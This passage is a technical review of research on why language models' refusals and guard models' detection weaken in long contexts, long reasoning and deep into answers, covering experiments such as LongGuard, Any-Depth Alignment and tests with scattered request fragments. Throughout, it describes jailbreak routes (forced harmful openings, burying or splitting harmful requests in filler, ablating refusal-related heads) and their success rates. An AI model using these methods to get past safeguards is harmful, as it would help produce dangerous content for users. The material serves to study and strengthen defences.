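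The ratio also can't detect dilution in the strict sense. The request and the puzzle are both in the prompt, and within one head the softmax divides their attention by the same total. Extra reasoning tokens increase that total and shrink both shares by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens could cut the request's share of attention to about a quarter of what it was and leave the ratio at 0.190.

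The 17% fall therefore means that the request's attention scores dropped relative to the puzzle's. One possible reason is that a query at the end of a long puzzle solution matches the puzzle's clues better than it matches the request. Attention maps for ten attacked prompts are closer to direct evidence of dilution, although they don't compare different lengths. They show that as Qwen3-14B began its harmful answer, most attention went to the harmless reasoning and little to the request.

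The researchers also switched off the heads whose ratio fell most with length. This lowered the refusal component more than switching off the same number of random heads, and heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than later ones. (The number of heads is 60 in the text but 6 in the figure captions.) These heads evidently support the refusal signal, much like the eight that Arditi and colleagues found, but the experiment doesn't establish whether their loss of attention causes the decline. One could test that by restoring their attention to the request after 47,000 tokens and checking whether the component recovers.

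As the reasoning grows, the request gets farther from the measured token and makes up less of the text, and the model has processed more puzzle content. These changes happen together, so the experiment can't separate dilution from the other explanations. The researchers also used the same refusal direction at every length, so the signal may have changed direction as well as weakened.

Rotary angles new to the whole model can't account for all of the decline. Qwen lists a native context window of 32,768 tokens for Qwen3-14B, which developers can extend with YaRN. The 47,000-token reading lies outside that window, so the rotary angles there were either new to the model or rescaled. But the readings up to 31,000 tokens lie inside it, and the study reports a consistent decline across the lengths. Angles that were new only to refusal training could still account for all of it.

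My main reservation would apply even with perfect controls for length: the readings stop too early.

In the full runs, Qwen3-14B finished the puzzle, reasoned about the request, and then answered. The researchers measured the component at the end of the puzzle reasoning, before the model turned to the request. A low value there may partly reflect that the model was still working on the puzzle, and the component could rise again afterwards.

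### Reasoning about the request itself

When the reasoning concerns the request, the refusal signal doesn't necessarily fade with length. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal score rose gradually, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the few fixed formatting tokens that close the reasoning. Better-aligned models, including a Qwen3 reasoning model, had little or no drop.

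The refusal signal collapses within a few tokens, which gradual dilution can't explain. Yin and colleagues traced the collapse to a small set of attention heads that suppress refusal. Switching off about 3% of heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. On one benchmark, the rate was about 32% for two of the unmodified models. Cutting the reasoning short also made the collapse smaller and refusals more frequent, which agrees with the s1-32B pilot.

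These results are compatible with the decline in Qwen3-14B. Reasoning about a harmful request tends to restate it, so harmful words stay close to the current token, whereas 47,000 tokens about a puzzle contain no harmful words. Yin and colleagues also rescaled the positions in every reasoning text to run from 0 to 100, so their curves don't show how the score varies with absolute position.

Reasoning can strengthen refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) subtracted the refusal direction from the activations of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model while it responded to 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. The model complied with 39% of the requests when its original reasoning was kept, 70% when it had no reasoning, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning under the intervention.

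The new reasoning alone, with the intervention switched off, still produced 48% compliance. Part of the decision is therefore in the written text, where a projection at one token can miss it. This result comes from only one model, and Yang and colleagues didn't vary the length of the reasoning, but their results make it unlikely that reasoning weakens refusal merely by making the context longer.

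Measurements of the refusal signal also depend on the token position. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that, at the start of reasoning, the deep layers favour openings such as "Okay" over refusal words, whether or not the model eventually refuses. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026), researchers swapped activations between 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The effect on refusal peaked in the middle of the prompt, weakened, and recovered only partly at the last token, so a reading at the last token alone can understate the signal.

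*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses a method that doesn't require choosing a token in advance. The researchers cut the reasoning after each sentence, let the model finish it ten times, and scored the answers. Applying this method to long puzzle reasoning would show whether the chance of refusal declines steadily or drops at a particular sentence.

### Why refusal training concentrates on the first answer tokens

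Response depth, the number of tokens a model has already written in its answer, is a second kind of position that refusal training covers poorly. Refusals in safety data nearly always begin at the start of the response, and even a 100-token refusal seems to teach a model mostly about the refusal's first few tokens.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain this by how training updates work. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the usual training loss, −log p, raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. A model without safety training rarely starts its answer with "I cannot", so the update on those words is large. Once those words are in place, the model can already continue the refusal fairly well, so training on the later tokens changes it less.

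Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and for a common form of preference training. Suppose the untrained model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of its next-token probabilities at those positions is then smaller than

C × √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the model's scores respond to changes in its parameters. For ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.14 C.

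Real models' predictions are far less certain than that. In the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but settled at only about 0.5. At that probability, the bound is C itself, which implies no concentration. The measurements support the general tendency, but the theorem doesn't establish its size.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues give a related explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. Early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so they receive training signal from more terms of the loss. The team also compared the next-token predictions of the aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests. The KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer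 to about 0.5 by the twentieth token.

### Refusal deep in an answer

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) measured how refusal changes with response depth. They collected long harmful answers from a deliberately misaligned model, had other models continue them from various depths, and counted refusals in the next 50 tokens. On one benchmark, a harmful opening of 25 tokens cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after a harmful opening of 100 tokens.

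Zhang and colleagues then tried several remedies. They tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to refuse partway through harmful answers, at depths of up to about 100 tokens. They also tried inserting, mid-answer, the formatting tokens that normally open the model's turn, with no further training. Finally, they used a probe to classify the activations at those tokens. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers that Gemma refused, or that the probe flagged, at a depth of 500 tokens.

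| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned to refuse partway through | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Inserted formatting tokens | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Probe at the inserted tokens | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that deeper training only moves the failure point later in the answer. The table supports a milder conclusion, since the fine-tuned model still refused about half the time at roughly five times its training depth.

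Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B Chat. They trained one version on ordinary refusals, one on refusals that follow a 50-token harmful opening, and one on refusals that follow a 50-token harmful passage placed at varied points in a refusal. The table shows how often each version gave a harmful answer.

| Training | Harmful opening, 50 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens | Passage inside a refusal, 50 tokens | Passage inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
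|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 84.3% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| After harmful openings | 9.0% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 34.3% |
| After passages at varied points | 11.0% | 21.2% | 3.4% | 5.9% |

When the harmful opening was twice the trained length, failures more than doubled but stayed far below the 84.3% of the model trained on ordinary refusals. Training at greater depth thus reduced the weakness but did not eliminate it beyond the trained range. Varying the placement helped most with passages inside a refusal, where failures stayed under 6% even at twice the trained length. Golowich and colleagues' theorem likewise requires the relevant tokens to appear in varied places during training.

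Such gains may be easy to lose. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions cut the fine-tuned Gemma model's refusals at a depth of 100 tokens from 90% to 10%.

### Whether the signal is present but unused

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model deep in a harmful answer still has a safety signal, which the inserted formatting tokens unlock. Their probe results partly support this. They trained the probe on texts of up to 500 tokens, and its score stayed near 100% at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. It flagged only 0.4% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

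However, the probe learned to separate harmful continuations from harmless ones. At a depth of 2,500 tokens, it can use all the preceding harmful text, so it could succeed even if no trace of the model's original reaction to the request remained. The same misaligned model also wrote the harmful training texts and the test answers, so the probe might partly be detecting that model's style. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also worked when Gemma wrote the harmful text itself. Four other jailbreak methods succeeded 76.5% of the time on average against the unmodified model and 2% of the time with the probe.

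Inserting the tokens gives better evidence, because the model then refuses without an added classifier. Zhang and colleagues also tracked several refusal-related features in Gemma 2 on one prompt. The features were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and became active at the inserted tokens. This suggests that the information about harm remains available, but the refusal signal is largely absent until the model reaches a token where it was trained to either refuse or comply.

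Part of the effect may come simply from interrupting the harmful answer. Kwon replaced the activation at the start of a harmful answer in Qwen2.5-1.5B with an average from harmful requests, and refusals returned to 100%. An average from harmless requests had the same effect.

Bach and colleagues found a weaker trace of safety training in the output probabilities. At each step, they penalized the tokens that the base model preferred more strongly than the aligned model did. This cut the success rate of attacks that forced a harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. The difference between the two models' probabilities was evidently still informative after the opening, but the openings were only four tokens long.

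### Depth or harmful text

In most of these tests, deeper positions also have more harmful text immediately before them. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that this text is the main cause of the failures. The model trained on ordinary refusals failed 80.4% of the time whether a 50-token harmful passage opened the answer or interrupted a refusal.

Kwon's experiments explain how the harmful text suppresses refusals. A forced opening cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals from 100% to 3%, but the model's activations at the end of the prompt still indicated that the requests were harmful. Later tokens can't alter those activations. Blocking attention from the first few generated tokens to the forced opening raised refusals to 24%, while removing the same amount of attention to other tokens left refusals at 1%.

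Blocking the same attention in the base model, which has had no safety training, also reduced harmful content, from 64% to 25% of answers. When Kwon blocked attention elsewhere, the figure stayed at 64%. The opening therefore works mostly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text consistently, which doesn't depend on how far refusal training reached.

Within the answer, adding the harm direction back early restored more refusals than adding it late. Adding it over the forced opening and roughly the first seven generated tokens restored refusals to 42%, about as much as adding it throughout. Adding it only over the second half of an 18-token continuation restored them to 6%, even at double strength. A refusal signal that recovers late may have little effect unless something prompts a new decision about whether to refuse, as the inserted formatting tokens do.

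A long document followed by a user's request ends with those formatting tokens, so the model reaches a familiar decision token even at position 100,000. Weak refusal deep in an answer is therefore poor evidence that refusal will fail after a long input. That evidence is more relevant to long reasoning, where a model can write tens of thousands of tokens before the next formatting token.

The Qwen3-14B readings come from such a stretch. Inserting the formatting tokens after 47,000 tokens of puzzle reasoning and measuring the refusal component there would test how much of the decline is due to the place of measurement. If the component recovered, the information about the request would still be available at that distance. If it stayed low but recovered when a copy of the request was placed just before the inserted tokens, the likely cause would be distance or dilution.

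## Controlled experiments on length, dilution and placement

An experimenter who builds the text can separate distance from dilution by varying one and holding the other fixed, which isn't possible with measurements on long reasoning. *LongGuard* comes closest to separating them on a large scale. The guard models it tests label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, but don't refuse anything themselves.

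### Guard models on long texts

The researchers embedded safe and unsafe texts from 17 safety benchmarks in passages from Wikipedia. They first removed every passage that at least one of a set of guards labelled unsafe. The combined texts were 256 to 32,768 words long, with the benchmark text at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. 13 guards with 4 to 20 billion parameters labelled 30,400 texts.

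The guards' average recall, the share of unsafe texts they labelled unsafe, fell from 76.04% at 256 words to 25.10% at 32,768. Nine of the 13 became more accurate on safe texts over the same range. The extra length therefore made them more likely to answer "safe", rather than making them guess at random.

Part of the fall in recall comes from guards answering in the wrong format, which the researchers counted as an error. At 32,768 words, WildGuard did this 40% of the time and NemotronGuard V3 36%. But nine other guards did it less than 1% of the time, yet each still lost more than 40 points of recall. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard was the most robust, with recall falling from 84% to 69%.

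### The repeated-text control

To separate dilution from length, the researchers also filled whole texts with copies of a single unsafe passage, which kept the harmful share at 100% at every length. Recall still fell from 85.41% to 67.50%, a drop of 17.91 points instead of 50.94. *LongGuard* concludes that dilution causes most of the failure.

Repeating the harmful passage throughout the text removes dilution, but it also removes the harmless content and always puts a copy next to the decision token, so the model never has to rely on a distant one. Any of these three changes could account for the 33-point difference between the two drops. A better control would fill the first half of the text with copies of the passage and the second half with harmless filler. Comparing this with the reverse order would show the effect of distance while keeping the share of harmful text fixed.

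*LongGuard* also reports recall by the unsafe text's share of the words. On prompts, recall was 73.7% when the unsafe text made up at least half of the words and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. This comparison has the same weakness, because the lowest shares occur in the longest texts, where the unsafe text is also farther from the decision token on average.

Neither dilution nor distance from the harmful text can explain the remaining 17.91 points. *LongGuard* suggests that the cause is context window limits or positional extrapolation (handling positions beyond the trained range), but it doesn't separate the two. Some of this loss may be unrelated to safety, since Du and colleagues found that padding with spaces hurt ordinary tasks even when the evidence was next to the question.

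### Context windows and training lengths

*LongGuard* measures length in words. English text has roughly four tokens for every three words, so the longest texts are about 43,000 tokens. That is well within the 128K window of Llama 3.1 8B but beyond the 32K windows of Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen3's pretraining used sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). *Davinci-Tool* (2026) notes that the released Qwen3 8B has a 40,960-token limit with RoPE rescaling off.

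The table shows recall for six guards, grouped by base model.

| Guard | Base model and native window | 256 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B, 128K | 66.1% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| GuardReasoner | Llama 3.1 8B, 128K | 88.4% | 63.3% | 50.2% | 44.5% |
| WildGuard | Mistral 7B v0.3, 32K | 86.4% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| PolyGuard | Qwen2.5 7B, 32K | 91.9% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% |
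| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict setting) | Qwen3 8B, 32K | 87.9% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Qwen3 8B, 32K | 83.0% | 70.1% | 50.1% | 32.4% |

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard lost most of their recall by 4,096 words, or about 5,500 tokens. Both base models accept far longer texts, so rotary angles that were absent from all of their training can't explain the loss.

The pattern changed in the last doubling, from 16,384 to 32,768 words. The three guards based on Qwen lost 18 to 29 points, while the two based on Llama 3.1 lost 1 and 6. Llama Guard 3 had little room to fall further, but GuardReasoner had more. Exceeding Qwen's native context window is therefore a plausible cause of part of the drop at the longest length. Rescaling didn't prevent the drop in PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard, which evidently ran with YaRN's fourfold extension, since *LongGuard* used that setting for their base models.

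Angles that were missing only from guard training are harder to rule out. *LongGuard* describes that training as almost entirely on short text but doesn't give lengths. Average prompt length across its 17 source benchmarks ranges from 8 to 182 words. If the training examples are similarly short, a text of 4,096 words contains many distances that guard training never covered.

### Attention to the unsafe text

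In six of the guards, the researchers measured the share of the decision token's attention that went to the unsafe text, averaged over all heads and layers. This share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words. A fixed passage's share of the words falls 128-fold over that range, so the guards give the unsafe text disproportionate attention, but not enough to offset the filler. The score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe" also shrank in all six, and in several it often fell below zero, at which point the guard answers "safe".

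With repeated text, the margins of most of the six guards held steady or rose slightly, so the 17.91-point fall in recall probably comes mainly from the other seven. WildGuard and ShieldGemma caught almost nothing at 32,768 words with filler. If they did as badly on repeated text, they would account for about 10 of those points.

Across the 48 combinations of guard and length, less attention to unsafe text was associated with a smaller margin, and a smaller margin with lower recall (correlations of 0.65 and 0.83, respectively, after adjusting for length). But all 48 points come from only six guards, and a guard that attends more to unsafe text at every length may simply be a better guard.

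Liu has similar evidence from individual trials. In his code-retrieval task, attention to the planted code explained 35 to 58% of the variance in the model's loss, and context length explained 2 to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance barely dropped until attention to the code fell to about half its short-context level, and then the model failed abruptly. A guard with a similar threshold could maintain its recall through some dilution and then lose it quickly.

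To test whether lost attention causes the failure, which correlations can't show, *LongGuard* hid parts of unsafe texts of about 8,000 to 32,000 words. Hiding everything except the unsafe passage and the formatting tokens raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. Showing the same amount of random filler instead lowered recall to 24.0%, so the gain didn't come from having less text to read.

*LongGuard* doesn't specify whether masking the filler changed the tokens' position numbers. Attention masks normally leave them unchanged. In that case, the guards recovered much of their recall even though the unsafe passage was as far from the decision token as before, which would count against distance as the main cause. The experiment would also be close to a position-skipping test. Liu found that hiding filler this way can itself hurt retrieval, so the gain might even understate the harm from visible filler.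 If the researchers renumbered the tokens, the intervention also shortened the distance, so it can't separate the effect of distance from that of dilution.

A narrower intervention had a much smaller effect. The researchers picked the 5% of heads that most consistently attended more to unsafe text than to filler, and multiplied the decision token's attention to the unsafe passage in those heads by eight. Recall rose by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads did not help. This shows that attention has a causal effect on recall, but it leaves most of the loss unexplained. One possible reason is that other tokens relay information about the unsafe passage to the decision token, and the intervention didn't change what those tokens attend to.

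A comparison with the base models suggests that safety training on short texts still has some effect on long ones. At 32,768 words, the most selective heads gave unsafe text 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention in the guards as in their base models. Guard training mostly strengthened heads that already had this role. In five of the six pairs, attention to unsafe text fell more steeply with length in the guard than in its base model, so the added attention shrank as the text grew. These averages combine all placements, so they don't show how much of the effect remains at long distances.

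### Two repairs without training

*LongGuard* tests two ways to restore recall without changing a guard's weights. Chunked detection splits the text into segments of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each, and flags the whole text if any segment is unsafe. Attention-head sharpening lowers the softmax temperature in the heads that favour unsafe text, which concentrates their attention on the highest-scoring tokens. The final system uses a lookup table to choose settings based on text length and whether the guard is checking a prompt or a response.

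| | F1 score | Safe texts flagged | Tokens processed at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified guards | 64.9 | 16.9% | 1× |
| Chunked detection | 82.0 | 29.4% | 2.9× |
| Attention-head sharpening | 76.4 | 21.9% | 1.8× |

The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe. Both repairs also helped on four other test sets, including many-shot prompts. But each additional segment can trigger another false alarm, as with the maximum-based probes in the Gemini study. With 64-word segments throughout, the guards would flag 75% of safe texts at 32,768 words. Chunked detection can also miss harm that becomes apparent only when a reader combines two distant passages.

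The repairs also provide evidence about what causes the failure. Chunking removes dilution, long distances and any problem with the context window together, so its success doesn't show which of them caused the failure. Sharpening leaves every distance and position unchanged. At 32,768 words, the best fixed sharpening setting raised the F1 score from 40.2 to 56.2, which is good evidence that dilution causes part of the failure in these guards. Chunking with the best segment size raised the score to 78.1, and the additional 22 points could reflect distance, the window or the limits of sharpening.

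### Where the harmful text comes

Moving the harmful text within a fixed length of filler changes its distance from the decision token without changing its share of the words. If unfamiliar distance were the main cause, harmful text would be easiest to detect at the end and hardest to detect at the start.

The guards don't fit this pattern. On prompts, *LongGuard* found higher recall when the harmful text was at either end than when it was in the middle, and the gap grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 at 16,384. On responses, recall was highest at the start for every length, and no higher at the end than in the middle. *LongGuard* attributes the response result to guards relying mainly on safety cues at the start of an answer.

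Text at the start of a prompt is far from the response, but this may be offset because later filler can't alter its activations. Text at the end is close to the response, though the filler before it can alter its activations, and text in the middle has neither advantage in full. This would produce high recall at both ends of a prompt, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

Results for unsafe prompts placed last also show dilution, or at least an effect of filler, without a long distance between the prompt and the guard's answer. At 16,384 words, the guards caught 55.5% of these prompts, compared with 73.7% when unsafe text made up at least half of a prompt. At 32,768 words, they caught only 31.3% of those placed last. Dilution alone seems unlikely to explain this further 24-point drop, since the filler only doubled. The drop fits the prediction that very large attention scores from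 distant tokens disrupt even nearby attention once a text passes the trained range. Answers in the wrong format also contribute at this length, and software that cuts off overlong inputs could remove a request at the end.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested general chat models instead of guard models. They gave Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B numbered lists of social-media sentences and asked which ones were toxic, offensive or hateful. With the number of harmful sentences fixed, adding harmless ones lowered recall, as expected under dilution.

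They also moved the harmful sentences around in prompts of 1,500 tokens, a quarter of them harmful. All three models generally found the most harmful sentences when these were in the first third of the prompt and the fewest when they were in the last third. On two of the three datasets, however, Mistral did slightly better in the middle than at the start. Unfamiliar distances would produce the reverse pattern, though 1,500 tokens may be too short for any distance to be unfamiliar.

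*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined 80 harmful requests with long harmless texts and counted both refusals and harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 23.7% of the requests on their own and to as many as 58.8% when harmless text followed them. With about 20,000 tokens of text, its harmful answers became steadily rarer and its refusals more common as the request moved from the start to the end. A browser agent based on GPT-4o also complied more often when the request came first.

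Angles new to refusal training would produce this order, and 20,000 tokens is well inside Llama's window. Shah and colleagues suggest that distance matters because models give nearby tokens more weight and because the refusal comes directly after the request in safety data. But their comparison doesn't isolate distance. The sentence introducing the request changed with the request's position, and when the request came first, harmless text came right before the answer. That text could influence the answer however far away the request was.

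Qwen2.5 7B refused least when the request was in the middle, but also gave the fewest harmful answers there. Shah and colleagues conclude that the model often missed the request. Placement made little difference to GPT-oss-120b in the test with scattered fragments.

### What the filler is about

Shah and colleagues also compared filler on the request's topic with unrelated web-page code. At equal lengths, the related text led Llama 3.1 8B to give many more harmful answers. They suggest that the model attends more to related text, which leaves less attention for the harmful request. This is the dilution account with filler that competes strongly for attention, and it matches Liu's result that text resembling the evidence does far more damage than neutral text. However, web-page code differs from prose in form as well as topic, so topic alone may not explain the difference.

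*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) controlled for this better by pairing 400 risky instructions with three kinds of equally long context: random words, real documents on another safety topic, and the documents for which annotators had written the instructions. All four models tested, from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, were least safe with the matching documents. Random words and unrelated documents had about the same effect. Attention may not explain the difference, because a matching document can also supply material for a harmful answer or make the request look like ordinary work on the text.

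They then varied the length of the context, keeping the most relevant paragraphs in the shorter versions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe when 500 words of context were added and changed little with more, which suggests that the content mattered more than the length. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the context grew, so length or dilution seems to matter more for them.

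In guards, related filler has the opposite effect. *LongGuard* compared the Wikipedia passages most similar to each benchmark text with random ones. Recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with the related passages, and it improved in all but one of the guards. The researchers call this priming, meaning that related text keeps the topic of risk active. This is plausible because a guard looks for unsafe content, and a passage about explosives is weak evidence of it. For a chat model, the same passage can make a request about explosives look like part of a chemistry lesson.

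The kind of filler also affects how many unsafe passages guards catch. In 32,768 words of filler, six guards caught 49.0% of the passages when the filler was computer code, 38.7% of the same passages when it was Chinese Wikipedia articles and 27.3% when it was real chat conversations. But the guards already did 15 points better in code than in conversations at 256 words, so most of the 21.7-point gap between the two doesn't depend on length.

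Even unrelated Wikipedia text lowered the guards' performance far more than neutral filler lowered the small models' performance in Liu's retrieval task. One likely reason is that a retrieval question specifies what to look for, so the matching words can get much higher attention scores than the filler. A guard has to look for anything harmful, and its attention scores probably separate harmful words from ordinary ones less sharply.

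### From guards to refusals

In both guards and chat models, information about the harmful words has to reach the decision token. Evidence that filler weakens this step in guards makes the same problem plausible in chat models, particularly since many guards are fine-tuned chat models. But a guard is instructed to look for harm and only has to output a label, whereas a chat model has to detect harm while preparing to do something else. A chat model's refusal training also affects how strongly it responds to the harm it detects.

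The size of the effect differs between experiments. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* includes a control condition in which a plainly harmful request appears word for word inside a long context, followed by a neutral question. Across 15 models, 100% of responses were safe without added context, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55% at 64,000 tokens, but no other model fell below 91%. In some of the safe responses, the model may have failed to act on the request rather than refused it.

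GPT-oss-20b allows the closest comparison, because GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is a guard version of the same model. The chat model's safe responses fell from 100% to 99% at 64,000 tokens, while the guard's recall fell by 15 points in texts of about 43,000 tokens. The guard's test material was also harder. It missed 16% of the unsafe texts even at 256 words, whereas the chat model gave a safe response to every request without added context. Dilution may affect blatant requests less than subtle ones because models detect them by a wider margin.

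## Refusal rates of released models in long contexts

Chat models have more trouble with harmful requests that aren't blatant. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* also tested its 100 plainly harmful requests in a form where no single passage states the harmful goal.

### Harmful goals in fragments

The researchers made three versions of each request, split into two, three or four incomplete fragments, and scattered the fragments through the text of a book. They counted a response as safe unless it fully carried out the harmful goal, so the safe responses include refusals, confused answers and some partly harmful ones. The table shows average safe-response rates for the 15 models.

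| Form of the request | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in one passage | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Split into fragments | 56% | 43% | 42% |

Splitting the request lowered the refusal rate by 44 points before any text was added, and adding 64,000 tokens of book text lowered it by another 14. Nearly all of the drop from added text had occurred by 16,000 tokens. The sparsity account predicts such a drop from splitting, even in short texts.

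As the added text increased from none to 64,000 tokens, the rate for fragments fell from 91% to 40% in GPT-oss-120b and from 81% to 52% in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 85% to 78% in GPT-5.2. The rate rose in three of the 15 models, with the largest increase in Qwen3-Next, from 44% to 60%.

A model's compliance might change because it can't find the fragments, so the researchers built matching sets with harmless goals. GPT-oss-20b worked out 95 to 100% of the harmless goals at every length, while its safe responses to harmful fragments fell from 89% to 48%. GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash also did well on the harmless sets. Retrieval failures therefore explain little of the drop in safe responses.

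The same control makes the results for plain requests look less reassuring. When a harmless request appeared whole in 64,000 tokens of text, GPT-oss-20b identified it only 75% of the time. At that length, 99% of its responses to plainly harmful requests were safe, but some of them may have been safe because the model overlooked the request.

Placement made little difference to GPT-oss-120b, but the spacing between fragments mattered. In a 1,000-token text, its responses were safe 92% of the time when the fragments were side by side and 77% when they were spread out. At 16,000 tokens, the rates were 79% and 58%. The gap was already 15 points at 1,000 tokens and grew only to 21, so long distances can't be its main cause. Spacing only slightly affected GPT-oss-20b.

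More reasoning helped at every length. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b gave safe responses 12% of the time with low reasoning effort and 63% with high effort. The rates were 72% and 92% without added text. High effort removed 71% of the failures without added text and 58% at 64,000 tokens. This benefit faded only a little over this range, though in the direction that the theory of diluted attention suggested.

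The written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b suggests that it goes wrong by combining the fragments without recognizing the result as harmful. This happened in 73% of cases at 16,000 tokens and low effort, and in 13% at high effort.

Adding an instruction to the system prompt to consider possible harm had a similar effect. With four fragments in 64,000 tokens, it raised the rate of safe responses from 40% to 95% in GPT-oss-20b and from 13% to 67% in GPT-4.1. The models evidently retain enough information about the harm at that length to act on it, but by default they often don't check for it. The instruction also raised GPT-oss-20b's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive questions from 4.7% to 11.7%.

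### Risky instructions about real documents

Books are unrelated to the harmful request, whereas people usually ask a model about the document they have given it. The LongSafety benchmark from Lu and colleagues tests requests about a supplied document. It shares its name with another team's training dataset. Crowd workers collected web documents on sensitive subjects and wrote a risky instruction for each. The 1,543 test cases average 5,424 words.

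Lu and colleagues tested 16 models, mostly from 2024, placing the instruction once before the document and once after it. A case counts as safe only if both responses are safe. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 77.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.8%, and the other 14 models scored below 55%.

All 16 models did better when they received the instruction without the document. But the short version requires only one safe response and the long version requires two, which lowers the long score even if the document has no effect. If a model responds safely with probability p, two independent responses are both safe with probability p². The third column of the table shows p².

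| Model | Instruction alone | Two independent responses | Measured with the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.2% | 41.2% | 37.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7% | 20.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6% | 58.7% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 55.1% | 13.4% |

Two responses to the same instruction probably agree more often than independent ones would, so the third column overstates the effect of the scoring rule. Even allowing for an effect that large, the refusal rates of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B fell by about 40 points. For Mixtral 8x7B, the scoring rule could account for the whole difference.

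The drops in refusal rate for Llama and Qwen are large for texts of this length. The average document is roughly 7,000 tokens long and fits inside the 8,192-token sequences of Llama 3's main pretraining, so rotary angles could matter only if they were new to refusal training. Lu and colleagues' comparison of different contexts suggested that the document's content may also contribute.

Safety also varied with the type of task. When given documents, the models responded safely in 46.3% of question-answering cases on average, but in fewer than 30% of cases that asked them to write, brainstorm, summarize or rewrite. If refusal data consist mainly of direct questions, this difference could arise because the data cover too few kinds of task, and not because of context length.

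### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

*When Refusals Fail* used much longer contexts. Hadeliya and colleagues took tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which a model carries out multi-step tasks with simulated tools, such as web search or social media posting. They chose the easiest version of its 44 harmful tasks, which includes step-by-step instructions, so that failures would be due to the added text and not to the difficulty of planning. They also ran harmless counterparts of these tasks.

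In the main test, random tokens followed the task description.

| Model | Context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1M | About 5% without padding, 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2M | About 80% without padding, 10% or 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128K | Low, with a jump near the limit of the window | Fell by 10 points |
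| GPT-5 | 400K | Very high, with no decrease up to 150,000 tokens | Stable, but tested only to 10,000 tokens |

The two figures for Grok 4 Fast come from a discrepancy in the paper. The abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding, while the results section gives half the original rate, which would be about 40%. The rate fell in either case, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

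These refusal rates are hard to interpret as a measure of safety because the models' performance also fell in longer contexts, as the last column shows. Grok 4 Fast's scores on both harmful and harmless tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Its fewer refusals did not mean that it completed more harmful tasks, since a model that has lost track of its task may neither refuse nor comply. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often as its ordinary performance halved, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered those refusals. At 800,000 tokens its refusals fell again, while its performance kept getting worse.

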